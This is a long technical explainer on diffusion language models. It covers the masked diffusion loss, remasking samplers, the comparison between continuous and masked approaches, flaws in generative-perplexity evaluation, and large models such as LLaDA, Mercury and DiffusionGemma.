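Both processes leave the token unchanged at a visible position, so the difference there is zero. At a masked position, the process conditioned on the original text keeps the mask with probability 0.8 and reveals the true token with probability 0.2. The model also keeps the mask with probability 0.8, but it divides the other 0.2 among the whole vocabulary. If its softmax gives the true token 0.25, the model reveals that token with probability 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05.

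The bound measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities for each outcome and averages it under the first process. The masks have equal probabilities and contribute nothing. The true token contributes

0.2 × log(0.2/0.05) = 0.2 × 1.386 = 0.277

The 0.2 inside the logarithm cancels, leaving 0.2 × −log 0.25. For a step of any size d, the same calculation gives (d/t) × −log p(true token). Adding up the steps from t = 1 to t = 0, and making them smaller and smaller, turns the sum into an average over t:

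loss = average over t of (1/t) × sum over masked positions of −log p(true token)

The rest of the bound disappears because both processes have only masks at t = 1, and nothing is left to reveal as t approaches 0. Shi and colleagues showed that a finite number of steps gives a looser bound, so the continuous-time version is both the simplest and the tightest.

Suppose the text is "thanks for the fish", t is 0.5, and the program happens to mask two of the four tokens, giving "thanks ▢ the ▢". The denoiser gives "for" a probability of 0.25 and "fish" a probability of 0.5. The negative logarithms are 1.386 and 0.693, and 1/t is 2, so

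loss = 2 × (1.386 + 0.693) = 4.16 nats

A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. On average, half of the tokens are masked at this noise level, so the factor of 2 scales their loss up to an estimate for the whole text. The estimate varies a lot between random draws. If the program had drawn t = 0.1 and still masked the same two tokens, the weight would have been 10 and the loss 20.8. MDLM reduces this variance by spreading the values of t evenly across the texts in each training batch.

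Later work has kept this loss almost unchanged. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) uses it as the standard objective for large diffusion language models. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) masks only the answer and leaves the user's question visible, which teaches the model to respond to prompts.

### Between BERT and random-order writing

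BERT also learns by filling in blanks, and Sahoo and colleagues describe the masked diffusion loss as a weighted average of BERT's losses. Two details allow a masked diffusion model to write text rather than only fill gaps.

| | Hidden in training | Weight of each guess | Probability of a whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | About 15% of the tokens | Equal | None |
| Masked diffusion | Any share, from none to all | 1/t | A bound |
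| Autoregressive model | Everything from the next token on | Equal | Exact |

BERT is almost always trained with most of the sentence visible, so it doesn't learn to generate text from a fully masked sequence. A masked diffusion model trains at every level of masking, including nearly complete masking, and the 1/t weights turn its prediction losses into a bound on the likelihood.

The same loss is also the loss of an autoregressive model that writes in random order. In "all the", the program can hide both tokens, only the first or only the second. It makes two guesses when both are hidden and one in each of the other cases, and averaging over t gives each of these four guesses a weight of one half. Two of the guesses form the left-to-right order, "all" and then "the" given "all", and the other two form the right-to-left order. With the earlier probabilities of 0.34 and 0.10 for the two orders,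 the loss is the average of 1.08 and 2.30, or 1.69, which corresponds to the effective probability of 0.18 calculated earlier for the bound.

Ou et al. proved that this holds for texts of any length. It explains why the expected loss does not depend on how quickly the corruption masks tokens, a result that Sahoo et al. and Shi et al. had derived in another way. Faster masking changes when each token disappears, but every order remains equally likely.

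Training for all orders is a much larger task. For a text of ten tokens, a left-to-right model learns to predict each token from one context, for a total of ten predictions. A random-order model may have to predict each token from any of the 512 possible subsets of the other nine, for a total of 5,120. Its predictions for different orders are also not guaranteed to agree. Ou and colleagues suggest that the model acts like an ensemble of many autoregressive models and so could be more robust than one with a fixed order.

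### Writing a sentence

To generate text, the program starts with a row of masks and repeats four operations:

1. Run the denoiser, which gives a softmax distribution at every masked position.
2. Choose which positions to fill.
3. Draw a token from the distribution at each chosen position.
4. Leave the other positions masked and go back to the start.

If there is a prompt, its tokens stay visible throughout. The prompt can also be at the end of the text or on both sides of a gap.

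In this example, the program writes five words in four steps. The probabilities are invented.

| Step | Text after the step | Tokens drawn, with their probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ | |
| 1 | ▢ ▢ ▢ the ▢ | "the" 0.21 |
| 2 | thanks ▢ ▢ the ▢ | "thanks" 0.12 |
| 3 | thanks for ▢ the fish | "for" 0.90, "fish" 0.06 |
| 4 | thanks for all the fish | "all" 0.62 |

MDLM and MD4 choose at random which blanks to fill at each step. A step from masking level t to a lower level s fills each blank with probability (t − s)/t. With four equal steps, these probabilities are 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. Many larger models instead fill the blanks with the most confident predictions.

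It can help to fill fewer blanks in the early steps, when there is little context and tokens drawn at the same time can contradict each other, as in "she sell". Shi and colleagues therefore recommend a cosine schedule, which fills a 100-token text in four steps of about 8, 22, 32 and 38 tokens instead of 25 each time. They tested it mainly on images, where it improved a standard measure of image quality from 70 to 17 (lower is better), and found that it also helped with text.

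### Remasking

A plain masked model cannot correct "she sell". Its corruption process only turns words into masks, so the reverse process can fill in masks but cannot change a word that is already visible. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReMDM, a sampler that gives every visible token a small probability of becoming a mask again. The sentence can go from "she sell" to "she ▢", and with "she" now visible, the denoiser is likely to predict "sells".

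If the program remasks words, it has to fill blanks faster to stay on schedule. Suppose a text of 100 tokens is going from 50% masked to 40% masked. Without remasking, the program fills each of the 50 blanks with probability 0.2, which adds about 10 words. If it also remasks each of the 50 visible words with probability 0.1, it loses about 5, so it has to fill each blank with probability 0.3 and add about 15. The share of masks at each noise level is then the same as in training, and ReMDM works with an existing model such as MDLM without retraining it.

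One version of ReMDM stores the probability each token had when the program drew it, and is more likely to remask tokens with low probabilities. In the example above, it would be more than twice as likely to remask "fish", at 0.06, as "for", at 0.90. But the stored probability is never updated, so a word that looked certain when the program drew it keeps its high probability even if later words make it wrong.

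Another version first writes most of a draft, then repeatedly remasks and refills part of it before finishing. Spending more computation this way improves the text. When Wang and colleagues generated passages of 1,024 tokens, ReMDM with many steps nearly matched an autoregressive model with the same architecture on MAUVE, a score that compares generated text with human text.

Remasking does not train the model to detect errors, though. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that the training loss excludes the network's outputs at visible positions, so the network is not trained to judge words already in the text. One alternative is to train with a mixture of masks and random tokens. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) cites GIDD, a model of this kind that can change a token again after filling it in.

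### What passes from one step to the next

Every intermediate state of a plain masked model is a row of tokens and masks, however well the model is trained, because the program has no other way to store its progress. In a model like RADD, which does not take the noise level as input, the denoiser receives only the half-finished text. Someone could print that text after step 2, type it back in the next day and get the same distributions. ReMDM's confidence-based version also stores one probability for each visible token.

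The program can also record the distribution from which the model draws each token. In the example, it could record that "fish" had a 6% probability and what the alternatives were. Multiplying the five probabilities gives about 0.0008, the probability of drawing these words given the positions the program chose. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) likewise treats generation as a chain of partly masked texts and multiplies the probabilities of the steps to get the probability of the whole chain.

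The drawback is that the model doesn't carry forward what it has computed about the blanks it leaves unfilled. Over the four steps, the denoiser computes 13 distributions (5, then 4, then 3, then 1). The program draws tokens from five of them and discards the other eight, though it may first use them to choose which positions to fill. Suppose the denoiser has narrowed the last word down to "fish" or "help" after step 2. A continuous model could carry a vector between the embeddings of those two words into the next step, but the masked model carries only a blank, so the denoiser has to work out the candidates again from the visible words.

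## Why did researchers leave continuous embeddings after 2023, and were the reasons sound?

In *Continuous diffusion language models* (August 2026), Dieleman calls what happened to continuous models after 2023 an extinction. He had helped build SED and CDCD, and when other researchers gave up the approach he was surprised, partly because a continuous model can represent uncertainty about a single token.

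Dieleman suggests several reasons, all of which he calls "highly speculative". After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, researchers cared less about elegant theory and more about matching strong autoregressive models. Discrete models may have looked like the easier way to do that, because they have more in common with autoregressive ones. Plaid's 64-fold disadvantage in training compute also made continuous models hard to take seriously. Dieleman adds that discrete diffusion may have gained momentum by chance. He was building image and video models by then, so he watched the change from outside.

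Nobody can determine which of these reasons mattered most. But experiments can test whether continuous models really performed worse, and the experiments of 2026 are much better than those available in 2023.

### The 64-fold gap

To get their figure, Gulrajani and Hashimoto trained Plaid models of different sizes at several compute budgets between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and estimated the lowest loss achievable at each budget. They then did the same with autoregressive models. Both kinds improved at a similar rate as the budget grew, but Plaid always needed about 64 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

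In early 2023 people mostly judged language models by the perplexity they reached for a given amount of training compute. Dieleman points out that this ignores the compute needed to run the finished model. Meta had argued for counting that compute when it released its LLaMA model that February, but he doubts that people had absorbed the argument yet.

A gap also sounds larger as a compute multiple than as a difference in perplexity, because loss falls slowly as compute rises. When Gulrajani and Hashimoto halved the compute for a small Plaid model, its likelihood bound rose only from 3.89 to 4.01.

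The bigger problem is that the figure of 64 compares Plaid with autoregressive models, so it cannot show whether masked models would do better. Nie and colleagues (2024), and later Sahoo and others, ran scaling studies of this kind on discrete models. But there was no directly comparable figure for discrete models until someone tested them and continuous models in the same study.

### The perplexities of 2024

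The case for masks relied more directly on perplexity. Lou and colleagues reported that SEDD's perplexity was 25–75% lower than that of earlier diffusion language models, and that it beat Plaid. MDLM improved on SEDD a few months later.

*Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*, by Yang, Guo and colleagues, collects figures for these models on LM1B, a dataset of short news passages, and OpenWebText, a dataset of longer web pages. Yang and colleagues trained Plaid themselves, with the same depth and width as the other models. All the diffusion figures are upper estimates computed from likelihood bounds.

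| Model | Kind | LM1B | OpenWebText, 250,000 steps | OpenWebText, 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-LM (2022) | Continuous | 118.6 | – | – |
| D3PM (2021) | Masked | 76.9 | – | – |
| Plaid (2023) | Continuous | 37.7 | 25.4 | 24.4 |
| SEDD (2023) | Masked | 32.7 | 26.8 | – |
| MDLM (2024) | Masked | 31.8 | 25.2 | 23.2 |
| Transformer | Autoregressive | 22.8 | 17.8 | 17.5 |

On LM1B, SEDD's perplexity is 72% lower than Diffusion-LM's and 57% lower than masked D3PM's, which fits the impression of a breakthrough, but it is only 13% lower than Plaid's. On OpenWebText, Plaid's perplexity is slightly lower than SEDD's, though without self-conditioning it is slightly higher, at 27.5. MDLM has lower perplexity than Plaid on both datasets, but only by about one point on OpenWebText.

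LM1B is also the less informative dataset. Its creators shuffled its sentences, as *Generative Frontiers* explains, so a model trained on it cannot learn how one sentence follows from another.

So masked models were ahead in 2024, and researchers were right to notice. Their lead was large over Diffusion-LM but small over the best continuous design. Other continuous models may have given the whole approach a worse reputation than it deserved. When Gulrajani and Hashimoto rebuilt CDCD from its published description, its bound was 4.23, worse than the 4.01 that Plaid reached with half the compute. But CDCD was not designed to optimize likelihood, and the copy probably differed from the original.

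### RePlaid, a fairer comparison

In May 2026, Yang and colleagues repeated the scaling comparison under the same conditions for all the models. Their model, RePlaid, keeps Plaid's method, including its learned embeddings of 16 numbers per token, but replaces its network with the one used by MDLM and by Duo, a uniform-state model from 2025.

All the models, including an autoregressive one, trained on the same text, SlimPajama, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. They shared a tokenizer, a batch size and nearly all training settings. The five compute budgets ranged from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. Self-conditioning requires more computation per training step, so RePlaid trained for fewer steps to compensate. In a separate experiment, models of about 0.1 billion parameters trained on OpenWebText for a million steps.

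| Model | Kind | Compute needed to match autoregression | Perplexity on OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM, with less noisy training | Masked | 14× | 23.1 |
| RePlaid | Continuous | 20× | 22.1 |
| RePlaid without self-conditioning | Continuous | 27× | 23.6 |
| Duo | Uniform-state | 22× | 25.2 |

Under equal conditions, continuous diffusion needs about 1.4 times as much compute as masking. Comparing Plaid's 64 with MDLM's 14 would misleadingly put the ratio above four. The network, the dataset and the budgets all changed between the two studies, so the drop in continuous diffusion's figure from 64 to 20 has no single explanation.

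Whether MDLM or RePlaid is better seems to depend on the column. The compute figures apply when each model has the best size for its budget. The OpenWebText models are small and trained for very long, on about 520 billion tokens drawn from a dataset of roughly 9 billion, and RePlaid benefits more from this. After 250,000 steps its perplexity was 24.9 and MDLM's was 25.0, so most of its lead came later. A small model that keeps improving with long training is useful in practice because it takes little compute to run.

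RePlaid's win on OpenWebText is narrow, though. Yang and colleagues left two masked models out of their ranking because they were trained with a decreasing learning rate, which improves scores. Those two, MD4 and a variant of it, scored 22.1 and 21.8, against RePlaid's 22.1. On LM1B, MDLM still beat RePlaid, 30.8 to 31.6. The scores are also only upper bounds, and the exact score that Turok and colleagues calculated for MDLM was 1.1 points below its bound, a difference about as large as RePlaid's lead on OpenWebText.

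RePlaid does show how much a continuous model's performance depends on its embeddings. With random embeddings that stayed fixed during training, its perplexity rose from 22.1 to 39.4, the worst of any diffusion model in the OpenWebText comparison. Removing the learned noise schedule raised it to only 24.4, and removing self-conditioning to 23.6. The choice of embeddings can therefore determine whether a continuous model looks competitive, and that choice has nothing to do with whether continuous diffusion suits language in principle.

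None of this evidence comes from models as large as the ones people use. LLaDA, a masked model, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, according to *Diffusion Language Models: An Experimental Analysis* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026). By the usual rough estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 10²³ operations, a thousand times RePlaid's largest budget in the scaling study. Yang and colleagues call the multi-billion-parameter range the critical next step. The scaling study also does not cover how continuous models respond to instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant.

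### Do small errors produce wrong words?

A common explanation for the shift is that Gaussian noise is a poor fit for words. In a typical version, Bertolani and colleagues argue that a partly denoised vector may not correspond to any word, that rounding the final vectors to words adds errors, and that a small change in a vector can cause a large change in meaning. This is plausible, but they do not test it, since all the diffusion models in their experiments are discrete.

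*CANDI*, a 2025 paper by Pynadath and others, gives a more precise diagnosis called temporal dissonance. Suppose each word in a vocabulary of 50,000 has a one-hot vector, with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else. Adding Gaussian noise to the vector for "cat" changes every number in it. If the number in the "cat" place is still the largest, it identifies the word. If not, it may still be larger than most of the others.

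| Noise level | Chance that "cat" is still largest, 2-word vocabulary | Chance that "cat" is still largest, 50,000-word vocabulary | Average share of other words that "cat" still beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.98% | 77% | 99.98% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 1.5% | 92% |
| 1 | 76% | 0.1% | 76% |

If the vocabulary has only two words, information about which words are likely is the same as information about the word's identity. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a noise level of 0.5 almost always hides the identity, because some of the thousands of other words will score higher than the correct one by chance. But the correct word, "cat", still scores higher than 92% of them, so the vector keeps a good deal of vague information about which words are likely.

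This matters because the noise affects every position at once. A language model has to learn how words constrain each other, for instance that "she" goes with "sells" rather than "sell". But when there is enough noise to make the task non-trivial, the model can hardly identify any of the neighbouring words. *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this corruption as one that looks smooth mathematically but loses each token's identity within a few steps. A half-masked sentence doesn't have this problem, because half its words are still clear.

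CANDI's remedy is to combine the two methods. Each position holds a noisy vector until a random time, when its true token appears. The denoiser therefore always learns from a mixture of clean tokens and noisy vectors.

Davis, Roos and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design Space of Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, found another difficulty. Near the end of generation, when little noise remains, a tiny movement of the vector that would be harmless at high noise can change the word. In the earlier example, "cat" is at (1, 0) and "dog" is at (0, 1). If the context favours neither word, a noisy vector at (0.52, 0.48) has a 51% chance of having come from "cat" at a noise level of 1 and a 98% chance at a noise level of 0.1. Moving the vector to (0.48, 0.52) lowers these chances to 49% and 2%.

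During training, the denoiser almost never sees a vector halfway between two words at a low noise level, since a lightly corrupted "cat" stays close to "cat". Such vectors can appear during generation because the program moves each vector toward an average of the candidate embeddings. If several words are still likely at a position, its vector can end up between them. The denoiser has had little training on these vectors, and a small error there changes the token. In images, a comparable error might make a pixel slightly too dark.

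Davis and colleagues measured the effect by training models to solve school mathematics problems with short Python programs. A plain continuous model with one-hot vectors got at most 4.42% right, compared with 28.28% for a masked model and 33.74% for a uniform-state model. Nearly half of its programs failed because they used an undefined variable, as one would expect from a model that picks plausible but inconsistent tokens. Self-conditioning raised the score to 8.34%. Training on mixtures of words, to imitate the undecided vectors that occur during generation, raised it to 16.00%. Also revealing some true tokens, as CANDI does, raised it to 32.90%.

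This is the best evidence that the mismatch was a real obstacle and that discrete tokens help with it, but it applies most strongly to one-hot vectors. RePlaid's learned embeddings seem to avoid much of the problem. On the same mathematics test, with a different training set-up, Yang and colleagues got 42.5% from RePlaid without self-conditioning, against 40.3% for the best discrete model, though they had tuned an output-sharpening setting that exists only for continuous models.

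Both groups also think that the usual training loss, cross-entropy, can make the problem worse. CDCD uses this loss, which pushes embeddings apart. Davis and colleagues found that noise then erases words at nearly the same rate as it does with one-hot vectors. When Yang and colleagues added cross-entropy to RePlaid's likelihood bound, the model's perplexity rose from 22.1 to 26.1. The seemingly basic conflict between noise and language was therefore partly due to how researchers had arranged the embeddings.

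### A score that rewards dull text

Many claims about the quality of generated text relied on generative perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to a second model, usually GPT-2. The most predictable text is usually bland or repetitive.

The four-word example from *Speech and Language Processing* shows why. Suppose the scoring model gives "all", "the", "your" and "that" probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A perfect copy of that model would choose words in the same proportions and have a generative perplexity of about 3.4. A broken model that always wrote "all" would score about 2.3 and appear better.

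More generally, the logarithm of the score is the sum of two quantities:

log generative perplexity = distance from the scoring model + variety of the generated text

A model can lower its perplexity under the scoring model by writing more like that model or by writing with less variety. *Generative Frontiers* calculates that if the distance from the scoring model stays the same and variety, measured as entropy, drops by 0.3, perplexity falls by 26%. Small changes of temperature, between 0.875 and 1, reversed the ranking of MDLM, Duo and CANDI while the word variety of all three stayed within a reasonable range. Pynadath and colleagues therefore recommend running each model at many temperatures and comparing the resulting curves. Duo did best when they matched the variety of real web text, and CANDI did best when they matched the text's perplexity.

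A rounding error had also inflated masked models' scores. Lou and colleagues had reported that SEDD's generative perplexity was six to eight times better than GPT-2's when neither model used tricks such as a lower temperature. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported that this score kept improving with more sampling steps, while the text got worse. With 50,000 steps, SEDD reached a generative perplexity below 15 but produced passages made up largely of the word "lane".

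They traced this to the way the program draws tokens. It adds a random bonus to the logarithm of each option's probability and picks the option with the highest total. With exact arithmetic, this selects each option with the right probability. But 32-bit numbers cannot represent values extremely close to 1, so the bonus can never exceed 16.6. With 64-bit numbers, the limit is 36.7.

The limit of 16.6 matters in a masked model because the mask is itself one of the options and, with many steps, has nearly all the probability at each one. Suppose a blank has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being filled at some step, and the denoiser gives a rare word a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the one to fill it. The word's overall chance is 1 in 100 million, so its bonus has to exceed the mask's by 18.4. Because the word's bonus can't go above 16.6, the word can be chosen only if the mask's bonus is below −1.8,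 which happens about 0.2% of the time. Rare words almost disappear, as they would at a lower sampling temperature. An autoregressive model doesn't have a mask among the options, and Zheng and colleagues found no notable problem there.

The correction was large:

| Numbers used in the draw | Generative perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 31.24 | 5.17 |
| 64-bit | 126.11 | 5.66 |
| 64-bit, with the 32-bit limit imposed | 28.64 | 5.12 |

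These averages come from only eight samples each, but the last row isolates the cause. In a larger comparison with correct draws, masked models scored around 100 and autoregressive models below 40 (lower is better), which contradicts the claim that masked models wrote better text.

The usual safeguard is to report entropy along with generative perplexity. Entropy measures how varied the words are within a sample, so it would catch the passage about lanes. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show that this isn't enough. One of their fake generators, which needs no training, prints the dataset's 400 most common tokens in order of frequency and then starts again, so every sample is the same and begins with a comma, "the" and a full stop. Its generative perplexity under GPT-2 Large is 19.6, compared with 35.3 for a real autoregressive model and 110.5 for MDLM. Its entropy,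 5.93, is higher than that of human text.

They also asked nine people to compare short openings written by twelve trained models. Plaid ranked second, and MDLM and SEDD were the bottom two. The comparison between methods is unfair because Plaid has 1.3 billion parameters and the masked models are much smaller. With 300 judgements, the exact order means little, and two models even ranked above human writing. Still, the ranking is far from what the 2024 scores suggested.

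The same caution applies to the newer results. RePlaid reached a generative perplexity of about 21 in its own paper, with 1,024 steps and self-conditioning. Yang and colleagues noticed that its output was less varied than real text, and they suspect that self-conditioning, which feeds predictions back into the model, makes it overconfident. Franca and Tong measured 70.6 for RePlaid with the same number of steps. Because the score can differ this much for one model, it is weak evidence for either side.

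The rounding error affected generated text but not likelihood bounds, so the masked model MDLM still has a small perplexity lead over the continuous model Plaid. But the error made masked models look ready to overtake autoregressive ones. That probably attracted people to the field, and they started with masking.

### Familiar methods and new ambitions

By the middle of 2024, training a masked diffusion model took little more than hiding words and reweighting a familiar loss. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* gives this simplification much of the credit for the large models that followed, because it made training easier and more stable. Developers could also reuse existing data, software and benchmarks for autoregressive models, and some reused the models themselves. Three of the five large diffusion models that Bertolani and colleagues tested began as autoregressive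 models and were later trained to fill in masks.

Zheng and colleagues proved that masked diffusion models are equivalent to older fill-in-the-blank models in both training and generation, apart from the weights in the loss. They therefore thought the word "diffusion" added little and, unlike most of the field, urged researchers to reconsider putting effort into masked diffusion.

Familiarity can't fully explain the move, because researchers had tried to make continuous models familiar too. Dieleman says that he and his co-authors designed CDCD to look as familiar as possible to people who already worked on language models, and they presented it as BERT with Gaussian noise. But CDCD still needed normalised embeddings, an adaptive noise schedule and self-conditioning to work well. A masked model needed none of these, so less could go wrong when it was scaled up. This simplicity seems the soundest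 reason for the move, and it would have been a good reason even if the two approaches had performed equally well.

The influence of ChatGPT is harder to judge. Its release helps explain why researchers wanted large models that could compete with autoregressive ones, but that goal would have led them to masked models only if they already believed those models would scale better. Continuous models, including Plaid, also kept appearing for months after the release. Dieleman's suggestion that chance played a part is plausible. Once a few groups had shared working code for masked models, other groups could build on that code more easily than they could repair Plaid, though RePlaid's results suggest that repairing Plaid would have been worthwhile.

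Transparency was not among the reasons researchers gave. Lou and colleagues promoted SEDD for its lower perplexity, its better samples, and its ability to trade quality for speed and fill gaps anywhere in a text. The last is a form of control, but they presented it mainly as an advantage over autoregressive models. The 2025 survey of discrete models also mentions control over length and format in contrast to autoregressive models. Neither source presents the readability of half-finished text as a reason to prefer masks. Researchers made the change for performance and simplicity, and readability was a by-product.

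## Which large diffusion models are masked, and what is known of the closed ones?

Most large diffusion language models with public weights are masked, including LLaDA, Dream and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion. The main exception is DiffusionGemma, which starts from random tokens. Mercury, the first commercial diffusion language model, is also discrete, but its developer, Inception Labs, does not say in its technical report whether the model uses masks or random tokens.

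### LLaDA and its successors

SEDD and MDLM had well under a billion parameters. LLaDA, which appeared in February 2025, has 8 billion. Its developers trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens with the fill-in-the-blank loss. According to *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025), they then fine-tuned it on about 4.5 million question-answer pairs, masking only the answers.

The network is an ordinary transformer, except that every position can attend to the words on both sides of it. Filling in a word can therefore change the computation at every other position, so the model can't reuse its earlier computation as an autoregressive model can.

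At each step the network predicts all the masked positions at once. The program keeps the most confident predictions and masks the rest again. Suppose four positions are still masked and the program should fill two of them. If the predictions are "for" at 0.90, "the" at 0.70, "all" at 0.40 and "fish" at 0.06, the program keeps "for" and "the".

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), which introduced LLaDA, compared it with autoregressive models of similar size. Before instruction tuning, LLaDA beat Llama 2 7B on nearly all tasks and was roughly level with Llama 3 8B. After instruction tuning, it was slightly behind Llama 3. Its developers attributed this to the lack of reinforcement learning, which the other models had received. That may be right, but the comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from any weakness of diffusion itself.

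*Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* reports that LLaDA also beat GPT-4 at completing poems in reverse order. This task is awkward for left-to-right models, which often can't recall a fact in one direction after learning it in the other. Researchers call this problem the reversal curse.

Stronger autoregressive models of the same size, such as Qwen2.5, were still ahead of LLaDA. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) introduced iLLaDA, which keeps LLaDA's 8 billion parameters, masking and training from scratch but changes the recipe. It had the best average score among the models of this kind that its developers compared, both before and after instruction tuning. Bie, Cao and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese technology company Ant Group, had already scaled the LLaDA family up to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0* (2025).

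### Masked models that began as autoregressive ones

Dream, another masked model from 2025, was converted from Qwen2.5. Converting an existing model takes less compute than training a new one, because the model retains much of what it learned about language and the world and mainly has to learn to fill in blanks using context from both sides.

NVIDIA built Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion from Mistral and Nemotron models, in sizes from 3 to 35 billion parameters. Kuleshov and colleagues explain that NVIDIA trained it on autoregressive prediction and masked diffusion together, so the same weights can generate text either way. Some recent versions use two networks, a large one that processes the finished text once and a lighter one that does the repeated denoising.

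Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion writes in blocks of 16 tokens. It finishes one block by diffusion, adds it to the context and starts the next. LLaDA can also work this way, usually with blocks of 32. Blocks let the model write texts of any length, and the program can store its computation for finished blocks. But they also bring back part of the autoregressive order, because the model can't change earlier blocks, although it can fill in the tokens within a block in any order.

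### Mercury and Gemini Diffusion

*Mercury* (Khanna, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2025) describes two models for writing code, Mercury Coder Mini and Mercury Coder Small. It reports training them on trillions of tokens but gives no parameter counts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 1,109 tokens per second for Mini and 737 for Small on NVIDIA H100 chips. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, Small solved 90%, the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which ran at 201 tokens per second. On the harder LiveCodeBench, Small solved 25%, compared with 31% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

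The Mercury report says that generation starts from "random noise", and it defines clean text and its noisy versions as members of the same set of token sequences. That rules out Gaussian noise on embeddings, so Mercury is a discrete diffusion model.

The rest of the description fits both masks and random tokens. The fully corrupted text follows "a known prior noise distribution", which could mean a row of masks or a row of random words. The training loss is

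L(x) = −average over t of γ(t) × log p(x | noisy text)

where γ(t) is a weight for each noise level. With masks and a weight of 1/t, this is the usual masked loss. With random tokens and a constant weight, it is the loss that Google DeepMind later used for DiffusionGemma. The report gives no value for γ.

Khanna and colleagues also say that their methods "extend" SEDD. Stefano Ermon, who runs Inception Labs, co-invented SEDD, but it worked with both masking and random tokens, so the connection doesn't show which one they use. The phrase "random noise" literally suggests random tokens, since a row of masks isn't random. This is weak evidence, though, because researchers use the phrase loosely.

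Kuleshov, who contributed to the Mercury report, could presumably say whether Mercury is masked. But when he and his colleagues listed the design choices behind large diffusion models in October 2026, they covered only LLaDA, DiffusionGemma and Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion; for Mercury, they discussed speed and quality. People who call Mercury masked are therefore guessing, probably because most of the open models are masked.

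Inception released Mercury 2 in February 2026 and called it the first diffusion language model built for reasoning in its press release. Ermon has since announced a successor in *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, describing it as the company's most capable production model.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Diffusion, from May 2025, is also closed. The company's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) mentions it alongside Mercury as a model available only through a proprietary interface, but doesn't describe its noise process. DiffusionGemma uses random tokens, but Google DeepMind may have changed its approach in the year between the two models, so this doesn't show what Gemini Diffusion used.

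### DiffusionGemma and random tokens

Google released DiffusionGemma in June 2026. It has 25.2 billion parameters but uses about 3.8 billion for any one token. Its developers started from the finished Gemma 4 model and retrained it with less than a tenth of the tokens used to train the original.

DiffusionGemma writes in blocks of 256 tokens, each starting as random tokens from the vocabulary. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* attributes the choice not to use masks to the fact that a filled blank is "locked in" even if the context changes.

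That is true of plain masked models, but Kuleshov and colleagues list remasking among the features of both LLaDA and Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion. The argument is stronger for a model built for speed. DiffusionGemma finishes a block in about 12 steps on average, so it must settle about 21 tokens per step. The more tokens a model draws at once, the more often they contradict each other, as in "she sell", and the more it needs to revise. Still, this argument rests on the model's design. The report's main results compare DiffusionGemma with other models, but not with a masked version of itself.

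The technical report gives an example of such a revision, in which both models were asked to state the answer to 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² before the reasoning. The autoregressive Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the calculation and then corrected itself. DiffusionGemma also initially predicted −1, but changed it to −15 and then to the correct answer, −25, while filling in the reasoning that followed. It generated the whole text in five steps.

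Each denoising step works as follows:

1. The network computes a softmax distribution for all 256 positions.
2. The program draws a token at every position.
3. It keeps the tokens at the positions where the network is most certain.
4. It replaces all the others with new random tokens.

The program measures certainty by entropy, which is zero if one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. A 99% to 1% split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.056. The program accepts positions from lowest entropy to highest, stopping after the one that takes their total above 0.1. If five positions have entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.90, it accepts the first four, because the total is 0.09 after three positions and 0.29 after four.

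The tokens it keeps can still change, because the next step draws a new token at every position. The program stops after 48 steps, or earlier if the average entropy is at most 0.005 and the most probable token at each position is the same as in the previous step. It then outputs these most probable tokens, which may differ from those it drew along the way.

DiffusionGemma also uses self-conditioning. Like CDCD in 2022, it averages the token embeddings, weighted by the probabilities from the previous step. It then passes the result through a small network to the next step. A position that now holds a random word such as "copper" can therefore still carry the information that "fish" and "help" were the leading candidates.

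### How Google trained it, and how fast it is

In the first stage of training, the network predicts the original text of a block in which a random share of the tokens has been replaced. The loss sums the negative log-probability of the correct token at all 256 positions, including the unchanged ones, which a masked model's loss leaves out.

The resulting model was good but slow. When its developers limited it to 48 steps, it often began with sensible reasoning and then repeated the same tokens. In the second stage, the model generated text with many steps, and training rewarded good answers while teaching the model to reach them in fewer steps. On two hard benchmarks, this raised the average score by 10 points and the number of tokens per network call from 5 to nearly 20. It also made the answers about half as long. Part of the speed came from making the model more certain of its predictions,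 since low entropy lets the program accept more tokens and stop sooner.

Each call to DiffusionGemma takes 13.56 milliseconds on one H100 and yields 19.74 tokens on average, or 1,456 tokens per second. Gemma 4 generates 204 tokens per second, or 303 with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them. When a chip serves one user, it spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, so processing 256 positions instead of one takes only 3.2 times as long. An autoregressive model can use each fetch for many users at once, and at around 32 simultaneous requests it begins to produce more total text than DiffusionGemma.

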